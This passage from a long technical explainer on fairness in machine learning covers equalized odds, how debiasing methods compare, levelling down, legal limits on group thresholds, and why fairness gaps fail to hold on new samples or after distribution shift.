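| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Closing most of the gap raised the overall error by less than one point. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. Most of the added error in the last row therefore comes from setting the weight too high, which a developer can avoid by trying several weights.

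Equalized odds sets no minimum accuracy loss of this kind, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. In practice, the accuracy lost depends on the scores and the method.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

A fairness method can look better than another because it started from a more accurate kind of model or because it left a larger gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt designed a large study of equalized odds to remove both advantages.

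They used gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each model alone and with whichever of five fairness methods it was compatible with, which made 20 pairings. Two of the methods alter the data before training. The others are the reduction, its grid search version, and FairGBM, which adds a fairness constraint to gradient boosting.

Each pairing had 50 randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per experiment. Cruz and Hardt ran 11 experiments, or 11,000 models in total. Ten experiments covered the five American Community Survey tasks, each run once with four racial groups and once with two. The last used a medical survey with three groups to predict heavy use of health services.

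"Unprocessing", which is roughly the reverse of post-processing, makes it possible to compare models with different gaps between groups. It keeps a constrained model's scores but gives each group the threshold that minimises errors, regardless of the gap. The result shows how accurate the underlying scores are.

Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and model B is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, A has the better scores. Adjusting A's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points should then give a model at least as accurate as B.

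In each experiment, Cruz and Hardt used validation data to pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness. They then set group thresholds on its scores for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. In all 11 experiments, this model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others on test data at every gap, within the 95% confidence intervals.

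Fairness-aware training can still be useful. In the main experiments with four racial groups, ordinary gradient boosting produced the most accurate scores on two tasks, while gradient boosting combined with a fairness method did so on the other three. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason the combination did better on those three. The reduction took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, whereas calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

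The study has several limits:

- It covers tables of data, where gradient boosting predicts well. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they note that scores may be further from the true probabilities on small datasets.
- It measures equalized odds and does not test demographic parity.
- It assumes that the developer can use each person's group at decision time.
- None of the five fairness methods was adversarial.
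- The training and test data for each census task came from the same 2018 survey. The medical test data came from a later panel of the same survey, and those results had wide confidence intervals. The study therefore says little about transfer.

### Where changing the model worked better

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, came to a different view after trying several methods on two datasets. In its *Conclusions*, CDEI reported that post-processing was the easiest to apply, while methods used during training had the potential to perform better but could be hard to tune. Adversarial debiasing was the most effective method for demographic parity, but CDEI could not get it to work as well for equalized odds. Both the reduction and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing did very well on equalized odds.

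The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CDEI's strongest result for adversarial debiasing concerns demographic parity, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. CDEI also used only two datasets. It described no step like unprocessing, so differences between the underlying models may explain some of its results.

Savani, White and Govindarajulu, in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), give stronger evidence against relying on thresholds alone. They used a validation set to adjust the weights of neural networks that had already been trained. In their simplest method, they multiplied every weight by a random number close to 1, repeated this many times, and kept the version that scored best. In another, they trained a second network to predict the size of the gap in each small batch of people, then used its gradient to adjust the model. On three tabular datasets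 and a set of celebrity photographs, changing the weights was much more effective than three kinds of post-processing.

Savani and colleagues scored a model on accuracy averaged over the two labels if its gap was below the limit, and gave it zero if the gap was above. A method that narrowly missed the limit therefore scored the same as one that failed completely. They also compared against standard post-processing tools, whereas Cruz and Hardt could set any permitted gap. Still, adjusting a model's weights can improve the scores it outputs, which changing thresholds cannot do. A developer with a good tabular model has reason to try thresholds first, while one with an image model has more reason to retrain or fine-tune.

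### Levelling down

Equal opportunity does not specify how high the shared true positive rate should be. A model satisfies it whether it identifies 80% or 40% of qualified people, as long as the rate is the same in both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to combining this freedom with the aim of maximising accuracy. Taking correct decisions away from the better-served group is often the most accurate way to equalise the rates, as it was in the post-processing example on Adult.

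In image recognition the effect can be worse. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested fairness methods on celebrity photographs. The models predicted attributes such as smiling or wearing a hat, and the groups were people labelled male and everyone else. The table shows averages over 13 attributes, comparing each method with an ordinary model of the same design:

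| Method | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Lower true positive rate | Higher true positive rate | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 90.1% → 87.9% | 61% → 52% | 74% → 56% | 12.5 → 3.8 points |
| FairMixup, which blends examples from the groups | 91.4% → 86.4% | 73% → 44% | 81% → 48% | 8.0 → 3.6 points |
| Reweighting | 89.5% → 89.1% | 57% → 60% | 72% → 67% | 15.2 → 7.7 points |
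| Adversarial training | 89.5% → 88.1% | 57% → 41% | 72% → 60% | 15.2 → 18.9 points |

The penalty and FairMixup closed more than half of the gap, but both groups had lower accuracy and much lower true positive rates. Reweighting brought the groups' true positive rates closer together and lowered accuracy slightly. The adversarial method made both groups worse off and widened the gap. Reporting only overall accuracy and the gap would make the penalty and FairMixup look like a reasonable trade-off.

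Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models. A large network can label nearly all its training images correctly, so there is almost no gap in the training data for a constraint to reduce. The gap appears on new images, and a method that uses only training data cannot determine which errors to move between groups. It can still narrow the gap by making predictions worse overall, because random predictions have equal error rates across groups.

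They recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. When they could not collect real images, they generated synthetic ones. This raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 90.1% to 90.4%, but the equal opportunity gap widened from 12.5 points to 14.3.

The gains were larger when they defined four groups by combining sex and true label and generated extra images for whichever group was doing worst. Averaged over 32 attributes, accuracy for the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 22.0 points to 12.3. But overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

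### Gains and losses on tables of data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for the same effect in tabular data and mostly did not find it. They tested eight methods, including adversarial debiasing, reweighting and post-processing for equalized odds, but not the reduction. The tests covered 44 tasks across five datasets and four kinds of model, and each was repeated 20 times.

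In 32 of the tasks, the groups differed by a single protected attribute. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the rate of positive decisions for the privileged group fell significantly in 133 and rose in 19. For the other group, it rose in 164 and fell in 8. True positive rates followed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, in which one group gains while the other loses.

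The average changes do not cancel out exactly:

| Method | Positive decisions, privileged group | Positive decisions, other group | True positive rate, privileged group | True positive rate, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 points | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |

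Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's rate of positive decisions by more than four times as much as it raised the other group's. Post-processing raised the other group's rate by more than it lowered the privileged group's, but much of the increase went to people whose true label was negative, and the other group's false positive rate rose by 5.7 points. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit because a positive decision is the favourable one. That is plausible for a job interview, but less so for a loan the borrower cannot repay. These changes are also measured in percentage points, so a small gain for a large group can affect more people than a larger loss for a small one.

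The remaining 12 tasks combined two attributes, such as sex and race, to make four groups. The most favoured group usually lost positive decisions and the least favoured usually gained them. For the second most favoured group, the methods raised the rate of positive decisions in 23 cases and lowered it in 25, so a developer could not have predicted from the group's rank whether it would gain or lose.

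Chen and colleagues think that tabular methods generally avoid levelling down because their effects carry over from training data to test data. Their models still made errors on 9% of the training examples on average, so there were errors that could be shifted from one group to another. Levelling down can still happen in individual cases. Post-processing for equalized odds raised the less privileged group's true positive rate significantly in only 14 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in 3.

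They also tried using MirrorFair to correct decisions for the less privileged group only. MirrorFair trains a second model on a copy of the data with altered protected attributes and combines the two models' predictions. Compared with applying it to everyone, applying it only to the less privileged group gave the privileged group more positive decisions in 19 of the 32 tasks and made almost no difference to the less privileged group. Overall accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks.

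The drawback is that the demographic parity gap was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. Total positive decisions also rose by 3.3 percentage points over the uncorrected models, compared with 2.3 points for ordinary MirrorFair. A lender with a fixed budget might have to reject other applicants to approve the extra ones.

### What each technique requires

Practical differences between the techniques often matter more than small differences in accuracy. Here, "constraints" mainly means the reduction method, and "post-processing" means group-specific thresholds.

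| | Adversarial debiasing | Fairness constraints | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Control of training, for models that learn by gradients | Control of training; the reduction needs a procedure that accepts example weights | Scores, or only yes-or-no decisions |
| Group labels for fitting | Needed, though a small sample can be enough | Needed for the training data | Needed for a separate labelled sample |
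| Group at decision time | Not needed | Not needed | Usually needed |
| Computing cost | Two networks, plus repeated runs for tuning | For the reduction, 10 to 100 times ordinary training | A few seconds once the scores exist |
| Random decisions | No | Yes for the reduction's mixture; no for a single classifier or a smooth penalty | Often for exact equalized odds; rarely for the other definitions if scores are continuous |
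| Adjustable strength | Yes, through α or λ, which do not correspond to a particular gap; needs retraining | Yes, by setting the permitted gap; needs retraining | Yes, by setting the permitted gap; no retraining |
| Who tends to lose positive decisions | Hard to predict; on Adult, mostly men, including many high earners | If the model cannot see the group, people with features typical of the better-served group | People near the threshold in the better-served group, or random members if only decisions are available |

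Savani and colleagues' fine-tuning falls between the last two columns. It needs the trained model's weights and a labelled validation set, but not the original training data. That suits a developer who has adapted a large general-purpose model and cannot afford to retrain it.

### What the law allows

Group-specific thresholds use the protected attribute openly, so they face the most direct legal challenge. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes US law at the time. Courts presumed government decisions based explicitly on race or sex to be suspect, but allowed some that served a compelling public interest. The statutory ban on unjustified disparate impact covered employment and housing, and applied regardless of intent.

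Using a protected attribute such as sex can make predictions fairer to the group concerned. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who applied one cut-off to everyone would detain women who posed less risk than some of the men released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court accepted this because it made the predictions more accurate. The court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

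In 2023, the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, as Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) note in an expanded version of the same paper. Colleges may still consider an applicant's own account of how race affected their life.

In the European Union, being allowed to process data about a group does not mean being allowed to treat that group differently. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. It does not exempt them from discrimination law, so a provider that may measure a gap between ethnic groups may still not be allowed to give each group its own threshold. These rules are still changing in both places and vary by sector, so a developer should check the current law before choosing a method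 that needs to know each person's group at decision time.

### Whether error rates should be equal at all

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) summarises the case for equal error rates in connection with COMPAS: if a classifier is wrong more often about one group, that group suffers more of the harm from its mistakes, which is discriminatory.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this is the wrong target. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, based on the harms and benefits of the decision. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 25%. Error rates will still generally differ between groups with different base rates, even if every risk estimate is exactly right.

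In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to set the risk threshold for detention at 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants (the paper prints these numbers the other way round, but its argument requires this order). White defendants with a 20% risk would go to jail even though the drawbacks of detaining them outweighed the benefits. Black defendants with a 30% risk would go free, and if most violent crime happens within communities, black communities would suffer most of the resulting harm.

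They also show that a false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. Suppose a court detains 200 of the 1,000 members of a group who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. If police then arrest another 1,000 low-risk members of the group for minor drug offences and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10% even though the group is worse off.

Less accurate predictions can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made black defendants' risk scores less accurate by replacing individual scores with averages. The false positive rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than random. At that point, a black defendant who would reoffend had a 57% chance of scoring higher than one who would not, compared with 76% originally. The original scores were slightly more accurate for black defendants than for white ones, which weakens Hardt and colleagues'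 argument that unequal error rates show where a developer needs better data.

The 2023 version extends the argument to other definitions of fairness and other decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that everyone with a stake in the outcome could agree to improve, under broad assumptions about what they value. In college admissions, for example, a policy that satisfied several of these criteria would produce a class less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise admit. They recommend choosing the outcomes first, then designing a policy to achieve them.

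The best reply is that a single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, a model trained on arrests will overstate their risk, and a single threshold will hold them to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and suggest predicting outcomes less prone to this bias, such as arrests for violent offences. They also accept that separate thresholds may be justified when a mistake harms one group more, when resources are scarce, or when decisions affect people beyond the individual. For example, a bank might use different lending standards to improve the distribution of wealth over time.

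Their argument about communities is also weaker for people the model misclassifies. Most residents may benefit from a safer neighbourhood, but a defendant who would not have reoffended is still jailed. If such defendants are concentrated in one group, it is reasonable to ask whether the rest of society should share more of the burden.

Cruz and Hardt mention a middle position, which treats unequal error rates as a reason to investigate rather than something to correct directly. A developer who finds a gap would first check the labels, the features and the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the labels are sound and the consequences are similar for everyone, there is a strong case for a single threshold. If the labels are biased, equalising error rates will not fix the problem either, because those rates are measured against the same labels.

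## Why a gap closed on training data reopens on new samples from the same population

A correction can fail on new people even when they come from the same population as the training sample. Training can close a gap by fitting chance patterns in that sample, which new people do not share. A test set may also contain too few members of one group to measure the remaining gap reliably. Both problems are worst for the smallest groups, which are often the ones the correction is meant to help.

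### How precisely a test set measures a gap

Under equalized odds, a gap is the difference between two rates, each measured in one subgroup, such as women whose true label is positive. If a subgroup has n people and a rate of r, the measured rate typically differs from the population's rate by about one standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n). The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so the smaller subgroup usually contributes most of the uncertainty.

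The debiased income model of Zhang and colleagues missed 44.6% of the 590 high-earning women in the test set (standard error 2.0 percentage points) and 43.5% of the 3,256 high-earning men (standard error 0.9). The 1.1-point gap therefore has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3 points (men missed more often) to +5.

The same test set measures other quantities much more precisely:

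| After debiasing | Measured value | People in the smallest cell | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.5% | 16,281 | 0.3 points | 83.9% to 85.0% |
| Demographic parity gap | 10.0 points | 5,421 | 0.6 | 8.9 to 11.2 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.5 points | 4,831 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 1.1 points | 590 | 2.2 | −3.3 to 5.4 |

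Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the false negative rates (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence that the rates are equal, because a test on this many people would miss a true gap of 4 points more than half the time. The original gap of 8.2 points was nearly four standard errors from zero, so there was certainly a gap to correct, but it is much less clear how much of it remains.

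Collecting more data helps slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the cell's size. Reducing the women's standard error to 0.5 points would take about 9,900 high-earning women. Only 11% of the women in the test set are high earners, so the developer would need a sample of about 90,000 women.

### What fitting the correction adds

Sampling error can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. But a procedure that searches many classifiers for one with a small gap tends to pick one whose gap is smaller in the training data than in the population. A more flexible family of models gives the procedure more such classifiers to choose from.

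Agarwal and colleagues derived a bound on this effect for the reduction, the method that enforces a fairness constraint by putting a price on each violation. For equalized odds and most kinds of model, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

|rate in the cell − rate among everyone with the same label| ≤ constant × 1/√(people in the cell)

The rate here is the share of positive decisions on new data. The corresponding bound on the model's extra error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset. If the training data have the same mix as the Adult test set, high-earning women make up 3.6% of them, and 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, is about five times as large for that cell as for the full dataset. Adding a million men to the training data would barely tighten the bound for women. Demographic parity is easier to carry over to new data because its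 cells are whole groups.

The constant grows with the flexibility of the model, so the bound gives a rate of improvement but not a usable number. Under the theory, each cell should have its own tolerance, wider for smaller cells, but Agarwal and colleagues set the same tolerance for every cell in their experiments, as developers commonly do. A tight tolerance on a cell of 50 people mostly makes the procedure fit noise.

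Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, showed this effect in large neural networks trained on celebrity photographs. The equalized odds gap differed between training and test images by more than ten times as much as classification error did, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the model generalized well.

Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers* (a different team from Agarwal and colleagues, despite the name), reached a similar conclusion about small groups by another route. They considered an objective that adds a model's error to a penalty on the gap, and worked out how much its measured value varies from sample to sample. Part of the variance comes from ordinary prediction errors. Another part comes from the fairness penalty, and its size depends on two things:

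- It grows with the square of the weight on fairness, so a stronger correction makes the objective noisier.
- It is inversely proportional to each group's share of the population. At a fixed sample size, halving a group's share doubles that group's contribution to the variance.

The number of people in a group is its share times the sample size, so this is the same dependence on small cells as before. Agrawal and colleagues found on 20,000 artificial examples that the fairness measure became noisier as the group or the positive label became rarer. (They predict that the standard deviation grows as 1/share, but their formula implies 1/√share.) The theorem applies to a fixed classifier, so it leaves out the extra optimism from choosing a classifier on the same data.

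### Nine datasets and a hundred splits

Agrawal and colleagues also tested how well corrections hold up on held-out data. They used one fairness measure for each of nine datasets, trained random forests at default settings, and applied three corrections: reweighting the training data, post-processing for equalized odds, and NLinProg, their own more general post-processing method. They repeated everything on 100 training-test splits of each dataset, dividing it into ten parts in ten different ways and testing on one part at a time.

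On four of the nine datasets, including Adult, no method reached equal rates between the groups. Results also varied widely between splits, and on nearly every dataset the corrected model was less fair than the original on the test data in many splits. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

The failure on four datasets is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because some were designed for a different fairness measure. The measure was equal precision on Adult and equal false omission rates on the other three. The false omission rate is the share of people given a negative decision who were truly positive. Post-processing for equalized odds corrects neither measure, and when base rates differ it can easily make precision less equal, as it did in the worked example on Adult. The standard form of reweighting is designed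 for demographic parity. Only NLinProg was designed for the measures used on those four datasets, and Agrawal and colleagues do not recommend it for general use because other methods give better combinations of fairness and accuracy. They acknowledge the mismatch between methods and measures when they discuss a follow-up experiment on Adult.

The scatter between splits is better evidence because it does not depend on the target, but it overstates how much a deployed model's gap would vary. Each test set was only a tenth of the data. For Adult, that is around 180 high-earning women if they are as common as in the usual test set, which would give the women's false negative rate alone a standard error of nearly 4 points. Some of the scatter therefore comes from the small test sets, and the rest from real differences between the trained models.

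### Splits, seeds and settings

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared fairness methods on five datasets, each with ten random splits into two thirds for training and one third for testing. Changing only the split caused what they called "surprising variability" in the fairness measures, and they concluded that the methods might be more brittle than researchers had thought.

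The smallest dataset records 118 firefighters who sat a promotion exam. Each test set had about 39 people, so large swings were inevitable. If those 39 were divided evenly between two groups and half of each group got a positive decision, the demographic parity gap would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) examined the code behind the comparison and offered another explanation. The study had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models that some of them relied on at default settings, so those models may not have fitted the data well. Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the original results directly, partly because the code didn't fix the random seed for its splits. They saw similar variability with default settings, and their experiments suggest that a lack of tuning often causes it.

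Both explanations are probably right. Tuning can make a model less sensitive to its training sample, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few people in the test set.

Data cleaning can also change the gap before any correction begins. Friedler and colleagues removed 2,399 Adult records with missing values. Schelter and colleagues point out that the country of origin is four times as likely to be missing for non-white people as for white people, so dropping incomplete records can shrink a group that is already small. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, warns that minor differences in data preparation and splits can significantly change results, and notes that published accuracies on Adult and German Credit differ between papers for this reason.

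Two training runs on the same data, split the same way, can end with different gaps if their random seeds or settings differ. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The developer chooses the settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the size of the network.

Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, varied all of these using *FFB*'s code and its seven fairness methods. *FFB* had used a single group of settings, and its top-ranked method was HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between the model and the protected attribute. On Adult, Ganesh and colleagues found that two other methods, including one that penalises the demographic parity gap, did as well or better under different settings. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of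 the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had not stood out gave good fairness scores.

When only the best runs of each method were compared, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. A published ranking may therefore reflect the settings used more than the methods.

Ganesh and colleagues also counted how often models of similar accuracy disagree about the same person. On Adult, 17% of people got different predictions from at least two of the ordinary models. The share was 30% for models trained with the demographic parity penalty and 47% for adversarial debiasing. With adversarial debiasing, the prediction for nearly half of the people could thus depend on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

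### Why the best run looks better than it is

When results vary this much between runs, training many models and keeping the one with the smallest gap on the test set makes the test result too optimistic.

Suppose ten runs all have a true gap of 5 points, and each gap is measured independently with a standard error of 2.2 points. The lowest of the ten measurements would be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors below the true value, so the best run would appear to have a gap of around 1.6 points. On new data, its measured gap would average 5 points, even though neither the model nor the population had changed.

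In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because runs tested on the same people share some of their measurement error and some runs truly have smaller gaps than others. But the developer cannot tell from the test set how much of the selected run's advantage was luck.

Schelter and colleagues found this mistake in Friedler and colleagues' code, which tried each candidate setting of a fairness method on the test set and returned the one that did best there. The code did no such search for the ordinary models underneath, so the comparison favoured the fairness methods.

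The usual safeguard is to divide the data into three parts. The developer trains on the first, chooses between runs on the second (the validation set), and measures the chosen model once on the third (the test set). The developer should also use only the training part to calculate the values for filling in missing data and rescaling features, or information about the test set leaks into the model.

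This does not prevent the same selection across a whole field. Narla notes that most evaluations use one dataset at a time. If researchers keep developing the methods that score well on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, some of the apparent progress may be specific to those datasets.

### Enforcing the constraint on separate data

In the reduction, one player trains classifiers and the other sets the penalties for violating the fairness constraint, both using the same data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, split the data between the two players. The first trains the model on one half, and the second measures violations on the other half and sets the penalties accordingly. Memorising the training half therefore no longer helps the model satisfy the constraint.

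The player that sets the constraint penalties chooses only about one number per constraint, so it has little room to overfit. Cotter and colleagues proved that, for two versions of this method, how much the constraint violation differs between the validation half and new data depends on the number of constraints and the size of that half, but not on how flexible the model is. This matters most for neural networks, where flexibility is the main worry.

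Their experiments used simpler algorithms without the guarantee. For comparison, they trained a model in the usual way with both players using all of the training data. The violation is the number of percentage points by which the worst constraint exceeds its limit on test data, averaged over 100 random splits of the training data:

| Dataset | No constraint: error, violation | Constraint on all training data: error, violation | Constraint on a separate half: error, violation |
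|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.6%, 7.5 points | 15.6%, 1.1 points | 16.9%, 0.5 points |
| COMPAS | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |
| Communities and Crime | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, none |
| Business records | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |

Enforcing a fairness constraint on the training data can fail when the model barely violates it there, as happened on COMPAS. The constraint was that no group's true positive rate could be more than 5 points above the overall rate. A network trained without the constraint exceeded that limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 on the test data. Enforcing it on the training data therefore had almost nothing to correct, and the violation on the test data only fell to 3.8 points. When the constraint was enforced on a separate half of the data, the violation was visible and the method could reduce it.

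Error rose on three of the four datasets. Some of the increase came from training on half as much data rather than from improving fairness. On both Adult and COMPAS, the networks trained on half the data fitted their training examples more closely but did worse on the test set, a typical sign of overfitting. The networks were deliberately larger than these datasets needed, so that overfitting would be easy to see. A developer with a simpler model would probably gain less.

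Google's business records showed no improvement. The task was to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business, and the constraints included a minimum true positive rate for each of 16 countries. The model still violated a constraint by 4.0 points on the half of the data used to enforce it. Much of the problem was therefore in meeting the constraints at all.

Post-processing can use the same idea more easily, because the developer fits only a few thresholds on the separate data. The result is still imprecise when groups are small. If the developer sets the women's threshold using 590 high-earning women and checks it on another 590, the errors from both steps combine, and the measured true positive rate will typically be about 2.9 points from its target.

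### Wider margins for small groups

Deng and colleagues proposed changing the loss instead of dividing the data. An example's margin is the score the model gives to the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer. A large margin means that a slightly different photograph would probably get the same decision. In their bound, each cell's contribution to the error on new data is proportional to

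1/(margin × √(people in the cell))

A wider margin can therefore compensate for a smaller cell. During training, the method subtracts a margin from the correct answer's score before calculating the loss, so the correct answer has to outscore the others by at least that margin. The main part of the margin is wider for rarer labels. It is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is a sample size adjusted for how the label is divided between groups, so it doubles when the adjusted sample is 16 times smaller. The developer can also widen the margin for the rarer group within each label. The finished model does not need anyone's group membership as an input.

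They combined this with the grid search version of the reduction and trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute and a tolerance of 1%. Under ordinary training, the equalized odds violation was 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. With the extra margins, the violations were 5.3% and 2.75%, respectively. The benefit was smaller for logistic regression. At the same tolerance, the test violation fell from 6.7% to 2.8% on Adult, but on the Dutch census it fell only from 4.4% to 4.35%.

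These figures come from the runs that did best on the test set, so they are probably too favourable. The new method also has more settings to tune, which gives it more chances of a lucky result. Its violation was lower on the test data than on the training data, both for the photographs and for Adult, which is suspicious because choosing runs by their test results tends to produce that pattern. Deng and colleagues did repeat the photograph experiment 20 times at the chosen settings, and the advantage remained. The drop from 20% is so large that selection probably doesn't explain all of it, but the final 2.75% needs to be confirmed on images that weren't used to choose the runs.

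### Correcting less and measuring more often

If a full correction adds noise, a weaker one may sometimes leave a smaller gap on new data. Agrawal and colleagues weakened reweighting by moving each example's weight only part of the way from 1 to its full value. They weakened post-processing by scaling down the chance of changing each decision. At half strength, the correction in the worked example on Adult would change half as many predictions.

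Partial correction gave a fairer result than full correction in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method. This is weaker evidence for partial correction than it seems, because in many of the combinations the method was scored on a measure it does not correct. If a correction widens the measured gap, applying less of it will look fairer.

A better-founded way to correct less is to set the tolerance for each cell by its size, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. If we can only measure a gap to within 2 points, requiring a gap of 0.1 points on the training data lowers accuracy without giving much assurance that the gap will be as small for new people.

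Repeating the whole procedure, including the tuning, on many splits shows whether a correction usually narrows the gap or did so only once. The developer should compare the corrected and uncorrected models on the same test people, because much of the sampling error then cancels out. It also helps to report the share of splits in which the gap widened, along with the average change.

A hundred splits of one dataset still contain the same people, however, so averaging over them cannot shrink the uncertainty indefinitely. Dividing the spread between splits by √100 would give a standard error that is far too small. A developer can instead use ten-fold testing, combine the predictions from all ten parts so that each person counts once, and calculate the gap from the full cell. For Adult, this would raise the number of high-earning women from 590 to around 1,800 and reduce the standard error of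 their false negative rate from 2.0 points to about 1.2.

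## Why a correction fails when the population changes

A correction fitted on millions of records would have almost no sampling error, but it could still fail in another hospital, state or year, because the gap between groups depends on the people a model is used on as well as on the model itself. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Whether a correction still works after a shift depends on what has changed and on which definition of fairness the developer chose.

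### Four kinds of shift

The groups' shares of the population can change, as when a bank opens a branch in a town with more young people. Base rates can change within a group, as when a recession raises defaults. Features can change, for example if applicants from a new region have shorter credit histories. The link between features and label can also change, for example if a new benefit lets people on low incomes repay loans they would once have defaulted on.

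*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a fairness gap stays the same. The demographic parity gap cannot change if the distribution of the features the model uses is unchanged within each group, because each group then gets the same mix of decisions. The equalized odds gap cannot change if the distribution of those features is unchanged among people with the same group and true label. The table applies these conditions to one kind of shift at a time and also covers calibration.

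| What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalized odds and equal opportunity | Calibration within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Everything within each group | Survives | Survive | Survives |
| Base rates ("label shift") | Features of people with the same group and label | Can fail | Survive | Can fail |
| Features ("covariate shift") | Chance of a positive label for people with the same group and features | Can fail | Can fail | Survives if the score is the true probability |
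| Link between features and label | Features within each group | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |

A change in group shares is the only kind of population change that doesn't break any of the fairness definitions, and it rarely happens without other changes. For example, the young people in the new town may be students, while those at the old branch had jobs, so the features of that group have changed too.

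### When base rates change

Suppose a lender has reached demographic parity between two groups, and then both base rates move to 30%:

| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Selected | 22% | 28% | 22% | 17% |

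The error rates have not changed, so a creditworthy member of either group has the same chance of approval as before. But a group's selection rate equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate, so it changes with the base rate. A 10-point rise in group A's base rate raises its selection rate by 6.0 points, and a 10-point fall in group B's lowers its selection rate by 4.7 points. The two selection rates were equal and now differ by 11 points.

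The gap opened because the groups became more alike. The two pairs of error rates are almost exactly what a score that is equally accurate for both groups would produce with a lower threshold for group A. The lower threshold made up for A's lower base rate. Now that the base rates are equal, a single threshold would give near-parity, and the old correction causes the gap.

A model that satisfied equalized odds before this shift would still satisfy it afterwards. This is a practical reason to use equalized odds where base rates are likely to change, though a different fairness definition may still be right for the decision.

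### When measurements change

Equal opportunity has a different weakness, which is that a shift in one group's scores can make the true positive rates unequal. Suppose the scores of truly positive people in both groups follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. The true positive rate is then 69% in both groups. If a new site records group B's scores 0.3 lower, perhaps because its older equipment gives poorer readings for that group, B's true positive rate falls to 58% while A's stays at 69%.

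Lowering B's cut-off to 0.2 would close the gap again, but only a developer who knows that the scores have moved would think of it.

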